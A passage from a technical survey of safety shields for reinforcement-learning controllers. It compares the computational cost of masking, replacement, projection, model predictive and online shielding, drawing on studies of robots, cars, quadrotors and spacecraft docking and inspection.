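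Factored shields can lead to worse policies, partly because agents lose time when they change blocks. With two agents, paths were 4 to 17 per cent longer than with a central shield. On one map, average reward fell from 74 to 38. The researchers also had to choose the blocks by hand. The method depends on a default action that is always safe. A robot on a grid can use staying in its cell as that action, but this wouldn't work for an aeroplane because it can't stop in the air.

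*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes an extension in which the shields of nearby agents merge when necessary, which reduces communication. Its own approach is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent has a separate shield that relies on what the other shields guarantee. For example, a following car's shield could assume that the lead car never brakes harder than a certain limit, if the lead car's shield enforces that limit. This replaces one large game with several small ones, but the limit may forbid actions that would have been safe.

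### Compositional synthesis under partial observability

The growth is worse if the shield can't observe the exact state. It then has to consider the set of states the machine could be in, and an action is safe only if it is safe in every state in the set. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, or about 137 billion for 37 states, although most may never occur.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into submodels, such as the four quarters of a map. They compute a shield for each submodel and permit only the actions that all relevant shields permit. Each submodel also includes the states just outside its borders, so that its shield can account for unsafe states there.

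The baseline was a single shield computed for the whole model. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze with hidden traps. In Evade, it avoids a faster robot, and in Intercept, it tries to catch one. The numbers in brackets set the size of the problem.

| Problem | States, whole model | Time | States, submodel | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
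| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The compositional method was about 11 times as fast on Obstacle(10) and seven times as fast on Evade(8,2). It was slower on the smallest problem, presumably because dividing the model and combining the shields also takes time.

Carr and colleagues write that their method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but their state counts support a smaller gain. The largest model for which they computed a single shield has 10,368 states. The largest they solved by parts, among those with a reported state count, has 49,235, about five times as many. They also solved a larger version of Evade by parts, but give no state count for the whole model because it timed out.

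Neither kind of shield allowed any safety violations. During training, agents with the combined shields completed the task in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for a single shield. After training, both reached 95 per cent. Carr and colleagues chose the submodels by hand, and suggest that a program could instead choose them by looking for groups of states with few transitions between them.

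Permitting only the actions that all the shields accept may also leave the agent with no action to take. The theorem for avoiding unsafe states proves that no permitted action leads to one, but it doesn't prove that a permitted action always exists. A designer would have to check this separately or provide a fallback action.

### Describing the safe set directly

A shield can also avoid checking every action by computing a simple description of the safe actions, such as a range for each motor. With six motors and 11 levels each, the mask needs 66 entries instead of 1,771,561. The policy can choose each motor's level separately because every combination within the ranges is safe.

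The shield excludes the safe combinations outside these ranges. In the earlier example of two motors with values between 0 and 1, the safety condition was u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 2.5. With levels at intervals of 0.1, 12 of the 121 actions are safe. The best pair of ranges, u₁ ≥ 0.7 and u₂ ≥ 0.9, contains eight of them and excludes the other four, such as (0.5, 1).

For continuous actions, the shield needs a description of this kind because it can't check infinitely many actions one by one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest using more flexible shapes than boxes, such as zonotopes, and solving an optimisation problem to make the set as large as possible. The shield may then have to run a solver in every control period, as it does for projection.

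## Replacement: the cost of returning one fallback action

Replacement with a failsafe action checks only the action the agent proposes. In the earlier example with six motors and 1 millisecond per check, masking needed 29.5 minutes to check all 1,771,561 actions. A replacement shield needs 1 millisecond, plus the time to evaluate the backup controller if the proposed action fails the check.

### What "constant in |A|" leaves out

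The time per step is at most c + b, where c is the time for one check and b is the time to evaluate the backup controller. Neither depends on how many other actions the agent could have chosen, so the bound also holds for continuous actions. The time still grows slightly with the number of action dimensions d, because to predict the next state of a control-affine system, the shield multiplies the N × d matrix g(s) by the action, which takes Nd multiplications. A seventh motor with 11 levels would make masking take 11 times as long, but would increase the number of these multiplications by only a sixth.

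Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex primary controller (here, the agent) doesn't make safety harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is useful in training, where the policy changes with every update.

However, the claim doesn't limit how long the single check takes. It also assumes that a failsafe action exists in every state the machine reaches, and the shield has to ensure this itself.

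### Keeping a fallback available

The shield must accept an action only if a fallback will still be available in the next state. One way to guarantee this is to use an invariant set, which is a set of states that the machine never leaves under the backup controller. The shield accepts an action only if every possible next state is in this set, and the backup controller keeps the machine there after a rejection, so by induction a fallback is always available.

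The shield can also store a plan that ends in a safe terminal set, as predictive projection does. For each proposed action, it builds a new plan that begins with that action and continues with the backup controller. If the new plan is safe, the shield stores it and executes the action. Otherwise, it continues with the old plan.

For example, the car at distance 1 from the wall with speed 1 may coast for one control period of 0.5, because two periods of full braking will then stop it exactly at the wall. The shield stores these two periods of braking as its plan. If the agent then proposes to coast again, the shield brakes instead, because coasting would bring the car to the wall at speed 1. Braking brings the car to speed 0.5 at distance 0.125, which is exactly its braking distance, so the second half of the plan is still valid. With a stored plan, the shield doesn't need to check the braking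 action again, so b is only the time to read d numbers from memory.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses this induction for cars whose view is partly blocked. At each step the planner looks for a "hopeful" plan that leaves a safe fallback for every state the other road users could reach. If it finds none, the car follows the fallback from the previous step. The guarantee requires a safe start and reachable sets that include every state the other road users could reach. In practice the method uses traffic rules to limit these sets, so the guarantee may not cover drivers who break the rules.

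The terminal set must also remain safe. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a stopped robot as the terminal state. In one simulated task, the robot must press the correct button, and a button can become forbidden the moment the robot touches it. Stopping there is then no longer safe, so the buttons had to be excluded from the shield's guarantee.

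A stored plan guarantees less without a suitable terminal set. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Black-box Simplex, which stores a sequence of safe moves instead of computing the states from which the backup controller can recover. This method ensures safety indefinitely only if the safe states also form a recoverable set for that controller.

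### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combines the invariant set with a simulated plan. The method assumes that the shield knows the current state and that the model predicts the next one exactly. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the machine from there into an invariant set within H steps without passing through an unsafe state. In each control period, the shield does the following:

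1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. If the resulting state is in the invariant set, it accepts the proposal. If the state is unsafe, it rejects the proposal.
3. Otherwise, it simulates one step of the backup controller and repeats the second step, for at most H states in total.
4. If it still hasn't reached the invariant set, it rejects the proposal and executes the backup controller's action from the current state.

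If the machine starts in the invariant set, the same induction keeps it in a recoverable state.

Bastani gives the time per control period as O(H) if evaluating either policy takes constant time. The test problem was a cart that must move right while balancing a pole, with four state dimensions and one action dimension. The agent and the recovery part of the backup controller were each a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, and the horizon was 100 steps. The invariant set is an ellipsoid and the safe set consists of k half-spaces, so the number of multiplications is roughly as follows.

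| Computation | Times per control period | Multiplications each | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's network | 1 | 200(N + d) | 1,000 |
| Invariant-set test | up to H | N² + N | 20 |
| Safe-set test | up to H | kN | 8 |
| Recovery network | up to H | 200(N + d) | 1,000 |

The total is about 104,000 multiplications, or 0.1 milliseconds at a billion operations per second, plus up to about 100 evaluations of the equations of motion. The recovery network accounts for almost all of the multiplications. Evaluating the backup controller once takes little time, but the check evaluates it at every simulated step, so a slow backup controller increases both b and c. For a car, a fixed rule such as full braking would take almost no time.

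A check takes longest when the backup controller stays safe but doesn't reach the invariant set within H steps. Bastani notes that the shield can safely stop such a check early and reject the proposal. It already has a valid fallback from the current state, so it only needs to reserve enough time to evaluate the backup controller. As with a time limit on projection, stopping early makes interventions more frequent.

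Trajectory planners for a passenger car and a quadrotor use the same principle. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) describes how to limit the time spent on online planning without sacrificing safety. In *Technical Report* (2019), every quadrotor plan includes a manoeuvre that ends in a hover. While the quadrotor executes one plan, the program predicts its future position and looks for a new plan from there. If the program doesn't find one in time, the quadrotor completes the old plan.

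Bastani's method also requires offline work. The invariant set contains states near an equilibrium, such as the cart at rest with the pole upright. A linear controller stabilises the machine there, and an optimisation program finds how far from the equilibrium this controller is guaranteed to work. The program searches over polynomials of degree 6 in the state variables, which have up to 210 coefficients for N = 4 and 18,564 for N = 12. For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows polynomially with N, whereas the size of a grid over all states grows exponentially. The cart's position doesn't affect its dynamics, so the region computed for one position can be shifted to any other.

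The environment adds little to the online computation. Verifying a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of ten obstacles in a plane would add 20 coordinates to the state. The online simulation only has to test each predicted state against the ten observed obstacles.

In the experiments, the shield kept every state safe over both 200 and 1,000 steps. Without it, the agent was also safe over 200 steps, the length of its training runs, and travelled further, but over 1,000 steps almost none of the states it visited were safe. With a shield that lacked the recovery network, the system was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it couldn't leave the invariant set. The safety proof does not strictly apply to this test, because the equations for the cart and pole are not polynomials and Bastani used an approximation.

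### Sampling a replacement

The shield can also replace an unsafe proposal with a random verified action. If it first determines the whole verified set, it loses the advantage over masking. It can instead use rejection sampling, drawing actions uniformly from A until one passes the check.

If a share p of all actions is safe, drawing actions at random until one is safe takes 1/p draws on average, and the probability that n draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, the average is 10 draws. Twenty draws all fail with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so a shield that stops after 20 still needs a failsafe action in about 12 per cent of these cases. Reducing this probability to less than one in a million takes 132 draws. With a limit of n draws, the longest step takes (n + 1)c + b, including the check of the original proposal.

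The average number of draws, 1/p, doesn't depend directly on |A|, but p, the probability that a drawn action is safe, often falls as the number of motors grows. If half of each motor's range is safe, independently of the others, then p = 2⁻ᵈ for d motors, and the average is 64 draws for six motors and 1,024 for ten. The number of draws can therefore grow exponentially with the number of motors, as the time needed for masking does.

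*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), the method by Shao and co-workers mentioned earlier, picks the safe sample closest to the agent's proposed action. Each action is a short motion plan that ends in braking, so the previous plan can serve as the fallback if no sample is safe.

The neighbourhood must be large enough to include safe actions. Suppose the car's agent proposes an acceleration of 0.7 when only values between −1 and 0 are safe. No sample within 0.5 of the proposal is safe. Samples within 1 of it lie between −0.3 and the motor limit of 1, so about 23 per cent of them are safe, and all ten samples are unsafe about 7 per cent of the time. The shield can save checks by testing the samples in order of distance from the proposal and stopping at the first safe one.

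Random replacements can help the agent learn, because they let it explore the whole verified set, whereas a failsafe controller keeps returning the same kind of action. In the quadrotor experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. But the random actions came from a verified set that the shield had already computed, so the result doesn't show that the form of replacement needing the least computation performs best. They also found that using a failsafe action and penalizing unsafe proposals was among the best methods. In an energy-management study by Ceusters and co-workers, which Krasowski and colleagues cite, failsafe replacement outperformed sampling.

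### Abrupt interventions and lost performance

A failsafe action can differ greatly from what the agent proposed. Thumm and colleagues mention sudden braking and high motor torques, which can be uncomfortable for people and strain the machine. Recovering from a full stop also takes time. If the car brakes from speed 1 to a standstill and then accelerates back to speed 1, both at the maximum rate, it covers half the distance it would have at constant speed. Bastani's shield limits this loss by returning control to the agent as soon as a proposed action passes the safety check, often before the machine has stopped.

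A strong intervention can also make the next one less likely. In the earlier example, projection left the car with full braking as its only safe action at the next step. Replacing the action with full braking from the same state (distance 1, speed 1) brings the car to speed 0.5 at distance 0.625, where it can safely choose any acceleration up to about 0.56. This is consistent with the quadrotor experiments, in which replacement intervened much less often than projection, although the replacement actions were random.

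Thumm and colleagues reduced failsafe interventions with a method they call proactive replacement. In their system, each of the agent's actions lasts for L control periods. In every period, the shield checks one period of the intended motion followed by a failsafe stop. Proactive replacement also checks all L periods and the stop before the action begins. If this check fails, the program samples up to M other actions uniformly and executes the first one that passes. If none passes, it executes a neutral action, such as not moving. The ordinary shield continues to run, so even an unverified neutral action can't cause a collision.

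In a simulation of a six-joint robot arm working near a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5 per cent of the agent's steps. Proactive replacement reduced this to about 0.25 per cent without reducing task performance. It was less effective in navigation tasks with many obstacles, because the random draws often failed to find a safe action. A related method that projects the action towards a nearby collision-free position worked better there, though the agent's reward was slightly lower than with the shield alone.

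The extra computation is usually small but can be much larger in the worst case. Suppose L = 10, a failsafe stop takes 20 periods, and M = 20. The ordinary shield checks 21 periods of motion at a time, or 210 over the whole action. If the proposal passes, the additional check adds 30 periods. If the proposal and all 20 samples fail, it adds up to 630, all at the start of the action. Thumm and colleagues report a similar pattern in measured times, with no significant overhead in a typical step but much longer times when the program found no replacement. They suggest drawing fewer samples, which would shorten these steps but leave more interventions to the ordinary shield.

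Penalising the agent for interventions adds no computation after deployment. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a simple constant penalty improved training. But in one navigation task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on interventions, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid them above all else and greatly reduced its performance.

More recent work also searches for alternatives before an intervention. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) reports violation rates of 1.14 and 15.43 per cent on two tasks in which a robot moves objects, compared with 9.90 and 26.09 per cent for the existing method Fast-LeWM. The success rate rose in both tasks. Because violations remain, the search can't replace a verified check, but it could propose actions for one to test.

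The shield can also switch to the fallback gradually. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a car that shifts its intended acceleration step by step towards the failsafe trajectory until the result passes the check. Ten steps can require ten checks. A gentler failsafe manoeuvre is more comfortable, but the car has to use it more often. If the car in the running example may brake at only half its maximum rate, it needs a distance of 1 instead of 0.5 to stop from speed 1, so the shield must intervene earlier.

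*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) builds such limits into the shield. Its method computes a safety game that also restricts speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating jerk requires four consecutive positions, so a simple version of the game for a road with 100 positions has 100⁴, or 100 million, possible histories. An improved version stores only the last three positions, because the next one completes the calculation, and this reduces the number to a million. The paper proves that, in general, no shield can work with a shorter history. A further version solves the game for the speed limit first and discards every history that breaks it before considering acceleration and jerk. Smoother interventions therefore require more memory and offline computation, even if the online check remains a table lookup.

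## Timing comparisons in simulation and training

Operation counts leave out constant factors, so they can't show which shield is fastest on a given problem. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) timed four shields on the same simulated task. Each pairs an explicit or implicit check with either replacement or projection as the correction.

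### Four shields for a docking spacecraft

In the task, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another that orbits the Earth passively. The state has six dimensions, three for relative position and three for velocity, and the action consists of three thruster forces between −1 and 1 newton. The spacecraft's speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance, so the limit is about 0.6 metres per second at 100 metres. Its speed along any axis also may not exceed 10 metres per second. Together, these two rules give four inequalities.

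The researchers calculated that the thrusters are strong enough to keep both rules satisfied from any state that already satisfies them. The four inequalities therefore describe the control invariant set directly, and the explicit check needs no offline computation.

Explicit replacement predicts the state one step ahead and tests the inequalities. If the predicted state violates one, it substitutes a thrust that puts the spacecraft on the boundary of that constraint. Explicit projection turns the same inequalities into control barrier function (CBF) constraints and solves a quadratic program.

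Implicit replacement simulates a backup controller for five seconds. This controller steers the spacecraft towards an elliptical path around the other spacecraft, where it could stay indefinitely without using fuel. Implicit projection follows the same simulated trajectory but builds constraints at points along it, which also requires computing how a small change in the current state would affect each later state.

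Dunlap and colleagues averaged the computation times over 100 simulations and divided them by the shortest.

| | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit check | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Implicit check | 11.31 | 13.33 |

The kind of check affected the time more than the kind of correction did. Switching from an explicit to an implicit check multiplied the time by 11.3 for replacement and by 4.1 for projection. Switching from replacement to projection multiplied it by 3.25 with an explicit check, but by only 1.18 with an implicit one. In absolute terms, the implicit check added about 10 units with either correction, and projection added about 2 units with either check.

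These proportions depend on the horizon, which was only five seconds. At full thrust, the spacecraft needs 120 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second. If simulation time grows in proportion to the horizon, following the backup controller for that long would add about 250 units instead of 10. The explicit check was unusually fast because four short formulas described the safe set, but its advantage would shrink if it took thousands of half-spaces to describe the set.

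The shielded controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, which computes the thrust from the state with a fixed formula instead of a learned policy. The researchers made it aggressive enough to break the rules. Its proposed actions change smoothly, whereas an exploring agent's can jump from one step to the next. Such jumps would make little difference to explicit replacement, but a solver that starts from its previous solution could need more iterations.

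The averages also hide occasional long delays. If a solver takes 50 times as long as usual in one step out of 1,000, its average time rises by only about 5 per cent. Dunlap and colleagues give only relative times, so their results don't show whether any of the shields would meet a particular deadline.

They recommend explicit checks wherever a designer can define a control invariant set. To correct unsafe actions, they recommend replacement when processing power is limited or a simulation has to run faster than real time, and projection for physical tests and operation if the computer can handle the computation. Projection interferes less with the controller, while implicit replacement switched rapidly between the two controllers.

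### Masks for continuous actions

The docking comparison doesn't include masking. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) developed three masks for continuous actions and measured how long agents took to train with them. All three masks need a convex set of permitted actions. In three of the four test tasks, this set contains only safe actions.

The **ray mask** draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the agent's action a, then shortens the distance from the centre:

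a′ = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)(a − c)

λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from the centre of the safe set, towards a, to the edge of the safe set and the edge of the full action range. In the example of the car that may coast or brake, the safe set is [−1, 0] and its centre is −0.5. If the agent chooses 0.7, λ_safe is 0.5 and λ_all is 1.5, so the mask changes the action to −0.5 + (0.5/1.5) × 1.2 = −0.1. A choice of −0.8 is unchanged because the two distances are equal on that side. The car can therefore still brake fully, which the simpler mask with a shared centre would have prevented. When the safe set is a zonotope, finding λ_safe requires solving one linear program.

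The **generator mask** lets the agent choose the coefficients of the zonotope instead of the action. The executed action is c + Gβ, where every entry of β lies between −1 and 1, so the action is always in the zonotope. For the car, c = −0.5 and G = 0.5, and β = 0.6 gives an acceleration of −0.2. With p generators, this takes pd multiplications and no solver, but the agent has to choose p numbers instead of d.

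The **distributional mask** is the closest equivalent to masking discrete actions. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. There is no simple formula for sampling from the rescaled density in several dimensions, so the program takes a random walk inside the set. At each move, it picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the set, and draws a new point between those limits according to the policy's density. With d action dimensions, it makes d³ moves before it uses the final point, so it makes 8 moves for two dimensions, 64 for four and 216 for six.

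The shield first has to compute the safe set. For the two quadrotor tasks, it solves an optimization problem to find the largest zonotope of actions that keeps the next reachable set inside a control invariant set. The optimization scales a fixed set of generators, with Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear containment test as a constraint. The problem is convex, but its solution depends on the state, so a solver has to run at every step.

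### Training hours on four tasks

In the Seeker task, a point must move through a plane to a goal while avoiding a round obstacle. The two quadrotor tasks require stable hovering. Walker2D is a two-legged robot with six joints, and its mask limits the joints' combined effort, as a battery might. This limit is the same in every state and isn't a safety condition. Stolz and colleagues report the following average training times in hours, for ten runs each on a server processor.

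| | Seeker (d = 2) | 2D quadrotor (d = 2) | 3D quadrotor (d = 4) | Walker2D (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.045 | 1.049 | 0.493 | 0.350 |
| Generator mask | 0.699 | 2.533 | 1.528 | 0.557 |
| Replacement | 0.823 | 2.782 | 1.765 | 0.880 |
| Ray mask | 0.865 | 3.140 | 2.031 | 0.962 |
| Distributional mask | 1.620 | 4.083 | 3.130 | about 60 |

Replacement can in theory need the least computation, but it came second in all four tasks because it drew a random substitute from the safe set instead of using a failsafe action. It therefore had to compute the same set as the masks first. After that, the generator mask needs only a matrix multiplication, while replacement has to test whether the proposed action is in the set and, if it isn't, draw another. The experiments didn't test replacement with one safety check and a backup controller, the case for which Krasowski and colleagues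 claim constant complexity.

Stolz and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to computing the set. The table allows a rough test of this if the generator mask's multiplication takes almost no time, because the mask's extra hours are then roughly the time needed to compute the set. On the Seeker task, the generator mask added 0.654 hours and the ray mask added 0.820, so computing the set would account for about 80 per cent of the ray mask's overhead. For the quadrotors, the shares are 71 and 67 per cent. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the generator mask also makes the policy larger and changes its gradient. On Walker2D, where the set never changed, the generator mask still added 0.2 hours.

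Quoting only how many times slower a shield makes training would be misleading. Training with the generator mask took 15.5 times as long as training without a shield on the Seeker task and 2.4 times as long on the 2D quadrotor, yet the mask added less than half as many hours on the Seeker task as on the quadrotor. Simulating the Seeker task, in which a point moves through a plane, takes so little computation that almost any shield will account for most of the total.

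On Walker2D, training with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as training without a shield. The cubic growth in the number of moves explains only part of this. From four to six dimensions, the number of moves rises by a factor of 3.4, but the extra time rose by a factor of about 23. Each move also requires finding the edge of a zonotope with 36 generators instead of four, and the two tasks may differ in the number of training steps. The researchers left the mask out of the reward comparison for this task because it was so slow.

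The learning algorithm's settings can also affect training time. Stolz and colleagues tuned them separately for each method, including how many steps the agent takes between updates. Without a shield, the 2D quadrotor took twice as long to train as the 3D one, even though it has half as many state dimensions. Small differences between methods, such as the 5 per cent between replacement and the ray mask on the Seeker task, are therefore weak evidence about the shields themselves.

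A shorter training run also doesn't help if the resulting agent performs poorly. Without a shield, the agent finished training on the 3D quadrotor in half an hour but didn't learn a useful policy. With the generator mask, training took an hour and a half, and the agent learned to hover. On Walker2D, replacement was slightly faster than the ray mask, but the resulting agent earned an average return of 235, compared with 1,942 for the ray mask.

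### Projection inside and outside the policy

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* times projection, which Stolz and colleagues did not, and compares it with the ray mask over 10,000 training steps on a pendulum. The ray mask took almost twice as long. Projection could use the constraints on the next state directly, whereas the ray mask first had to derive a safe action set from them. According to the paper, ray masking takes much less computation when the designer specifies the safe action set beforehand, because the set's centre is then known. The overhead also depended on the learning algorithm. It was only about a quarter as large for SHAC, which differentiates through the simulator and has to record every computation anyway.

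A designer who uses projection must also decide where to put it. It can be part of the environment, which then corrects the agent's proposed action, and the learning algorithm stays the same. Or it can be the last layer of the policy. The learning algorithm then has to differentiate through the projection, which means computing how the executed action would change if the proposed action changed slightly.

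In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) found that projection inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as long as projection in the environment on the same processor. They attribute the difference to the derivatives, which they computed with cvxpylayers, a general software library for differentiable optimisation.

The optimality conditions of the projection problem are equations that link the proposed action, the executed action and the constraint multipliers. Differentiating them gives a linear system, whose solution includes the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action. The system includes every auxiliary variable of the projection problem, so its size depends on how the shield describes safety.

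Markgraf and colleagues found the smallest slowdown in the navigation task, where the safe action set was a zonotope and the projected action only had to be a point inside it. If the zonotope has 20 generators, this takes 20 auxiliary variables. In the other three tasks, a whole reachable set had to fit inside an invariant set. If both sets have 20 generators, the linear containment test adds 20 × 20 + 20 = 420 variables, even if the action has only two dimensions. The slowdowns were largest for a quadrotor and a heating system, which have more state and action dimensions than the pendulum used in the fourth task.

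Some algorithms also need more projections when projection is part of the policy. TD3, one of the two algorithms in the experiments, learns from stored steps and estimates the value of the action the policy would choose next, so the program has to project that action too. A batch of 100 stored steps then requires 100 additional projections, whereas projection in the environment needs only one each time the agent acts.

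The extra derivatives don't always help. In the car example, projection turns both 0.3 and 0.7 into 0. A small change in either proposal leaves the executed action at 0, so the derivative is zero and the agent can't use it to improve. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It also affects projection in the environment, but there the agent relies on a learned estimate of each action's value, and errors in this estimate can lessen the problem.

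Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for A2C, projecting actions inside the policy produces the same updates as projecting them in the environment, so the extra computation has no benefit. With TD3, plain projection inside the policy did worse than projection in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some runs failed to converge. When they added a penalty for the distance between proposed and executed actions, the better of two in-policy variants matched or outperformed the environment version with a similar penalty on every task. A designer might accept a slowdown of 3 to 12 times for this gain when the simulation is small. They expect newer libraries to reduce the slowdown, and note that for some systems the projection can be split into smaller ones that run in parallel.

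A faster projection method can shorten training even when the algorithm needs no derivatives. Mestres and colleagues used their explicit formulas to train an agent that crosses a square area with circular obstacles. Each obstacle and wall adds a CBF constraint. The average time per training iteration was considerably shorter than with a QP solver, and the difference grew with the number of obstacles. Changes in the active constraints during exploration evidently didn't cancel the time saved.

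### Checking actions between decisions

Projection and the continuous masks run at every step. Some agents make decisions less often, so their shields can run checks between decisions. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service robot in a corridor, which doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. The shield can start checking the next choices as soon as the robot enters the corridor.

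They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves along corridors and must not run into itself or the other one. The shield works as follows:

1. When its snake enters a corridor, the shield works out where the other snake could be by the time its own snake reaches the next crossing.
2. For each corridor that leads on from that crossing, it builds a small model of the following h steps.
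3. A model checker computes the lowest possible probability of a collision in each model, assuming that its own snake makes the safest choices afterwards.
4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

For example, the designer might permit any corridor with at most twice the lowest risk. If the safest corridor has a risk of 0.02, the shield permits corridors with risks up to 0.04. At least one corridor always remains available, but even the safest may lead to a collision. In the game, the shield permits only the safest corridors.

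The checks for different corridors don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. If the other snake chooses a corridor in the meantime, the shield can update its result to remove some of the uncertainty, and can reuse earlier calculations.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, timed 200 shield computations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average was more than 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes.

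Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. If the longest time triples between 17 and 20 steps and keeps growing at this rate, it reaches 81 seconds at 29 steps, which roughly fits the measurements. At that rate, splitting the work perfectly across three processor cores would let the shield look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

Increasing the length of the snakes from 10 to 15 increased the measured time only slightly, much less than the theoretical bound would allow. The number of states is at most proportional to h × l^(n₁ + n₂), where l is the length of the snakes and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of crossings that each can reach within the horizon. With two crossings each, the increase in length could multiply the number of states by five.

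For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of 10. At less than a second per decision, an online shield could handle at least 21,600 decisions in that time. The two results come from different games and computers, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that online checking takes less computation when the agent visits only a small part of its state space, or when the environment changes and an offline shield would have to be recomputed.

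The method has no upper limit on how long a check can take. Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only when the agent can do something harmless, such as wait, if the shield hasn't finished. They also advise that the average time between decisions exceed the average time for a check. This keeps waiting rare only if neither time varies much. With a horizon of 20 and one second between crossings, the average check would finish in time, but the slowest would finish about two seconds late.

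Simulated training may leave the shield no spare time to run its checks between decisions, because a simulator can move the agent down a corridor almost instantly and then has to wait for the shield. If each check takes 0.1 seconds, 100,000 decisions add almost three hours to training.

### Training cost and deployment cost

If a safety shield adds a millisecond to each step, 10 million training steps take 2.8 hours longer. On a machine with a control period of 20 milliseconds, the same millisecond takes up 5 per cent of each period. Running many simulations in parallel shortens training but doesn't make each check faster, so it doesn't reduce the delay on the machine.

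Some of the work is necessary only in training. Once the policy is fixed, the program no longer needs the derivatives of the projection, and both versions compared by Markgraf and colleagues solve one projection problem per control period. The slowdown of 3 to 12 times therefore does not measure how fast either version would run after deployment. A ray or generator mask, however, needs the safe set for as long as it is in use, so computing that set, which is the largest part of the mask's training overhead, continues after deployment.

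Switching the shield off after training avoids that overhead but can make the agent perform worse. Könighofer and colleagues trained Snake agents with and without a shield, then let each play 1,000 games. Under one set of rewards that encouraged risky play, and with no shield during the games, the agent trained without a shield won 870 games and the agent trained with one won 698. The agent trained with a shield had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented, so it hadn't learned to avoid them. Penalising it for each blocked action raised its wins to 776 at best. When a shield was active during the games, all the agents won between 906 and 925.

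Learned safety filters move more of the computation into training. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes a filter for several robots, in which a neural network estimates whether a proposed action is safe. Training each model took two days on one GPU. The filter runs at every control step, 25 times per second, so the controller and filter together have at most 40 milliseconds per step. If the filter intervenes, the controller also has to replan from the resulting state, so an intervention can require computation beyond that of the filter itself. As with other learned checks, the network's approval doesn't guarantee that an action is safe.

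## Timing on onboard processors

The computer on a spacecraft or a small robot is often much slower than the server used to train the agent. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) measures how long a learned policy and three kinds of projection shield take to run on processors that a spacecraft could carry.

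### An inspection policy and three projection filters

In the test task, a 12 kg spacecraft flies around a second spacecraft and inspects 99 points on its surface. The state has six dimensions and the action consists of three thruster forces, as in the docking simulation. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, so one evaluation takes about 70,000 multiplications. Six barrier functions keep the inspecting spacecraft from colliding with the second one, flying too far away, approaching too fast, or exceeding a speed limit along any of the three axes.

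The explicit and implicit filters build their constraints and solve a QP as in the docking simulation. The implicit filter simulates its backup controller for 20 seconds in steps of 1 or 10 seconds, which gives 20 or 2 predicted states.

The discrete-time filter predicts the state 1 or 10 seconds after the action and limits how much each barrier function may fall by then. This suits a shield that runs infrequently, but the constraints are no longer linear. For example, a thrust F held for time t changes the speed along one axis from v to v + Ft/12. The limit for that axis applies to the square of this speed, so the constraint contains F², and the shield needs a general nonlinear solver.

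The researchers tested three commercial Nvidia Jetson boards and the Unibap iX10, a processor that tolerates some radiation. They used only each board's main processor, not its graphics processor. To time the filters without the policy, they used random actions in two groups of states, one guaranteed to be safe and one not. The iX10 gave the following times in milliseconds for the safe states, where the interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the measurements.

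| Filter | Interquartile mean | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.40 |
| Implicit, 2 predicted states | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.79 |
| Implicit, 20 predicted states | 5.60 | 5.57 | 8.72 |
| Discrete-time, 1 s, tolerance 10⁻³ | 4.21 | 38.6 | 17,362 |
| Discrete-time, 10 s, tolerance 10⁻³ | 8.83 | 317 | 60,000 |
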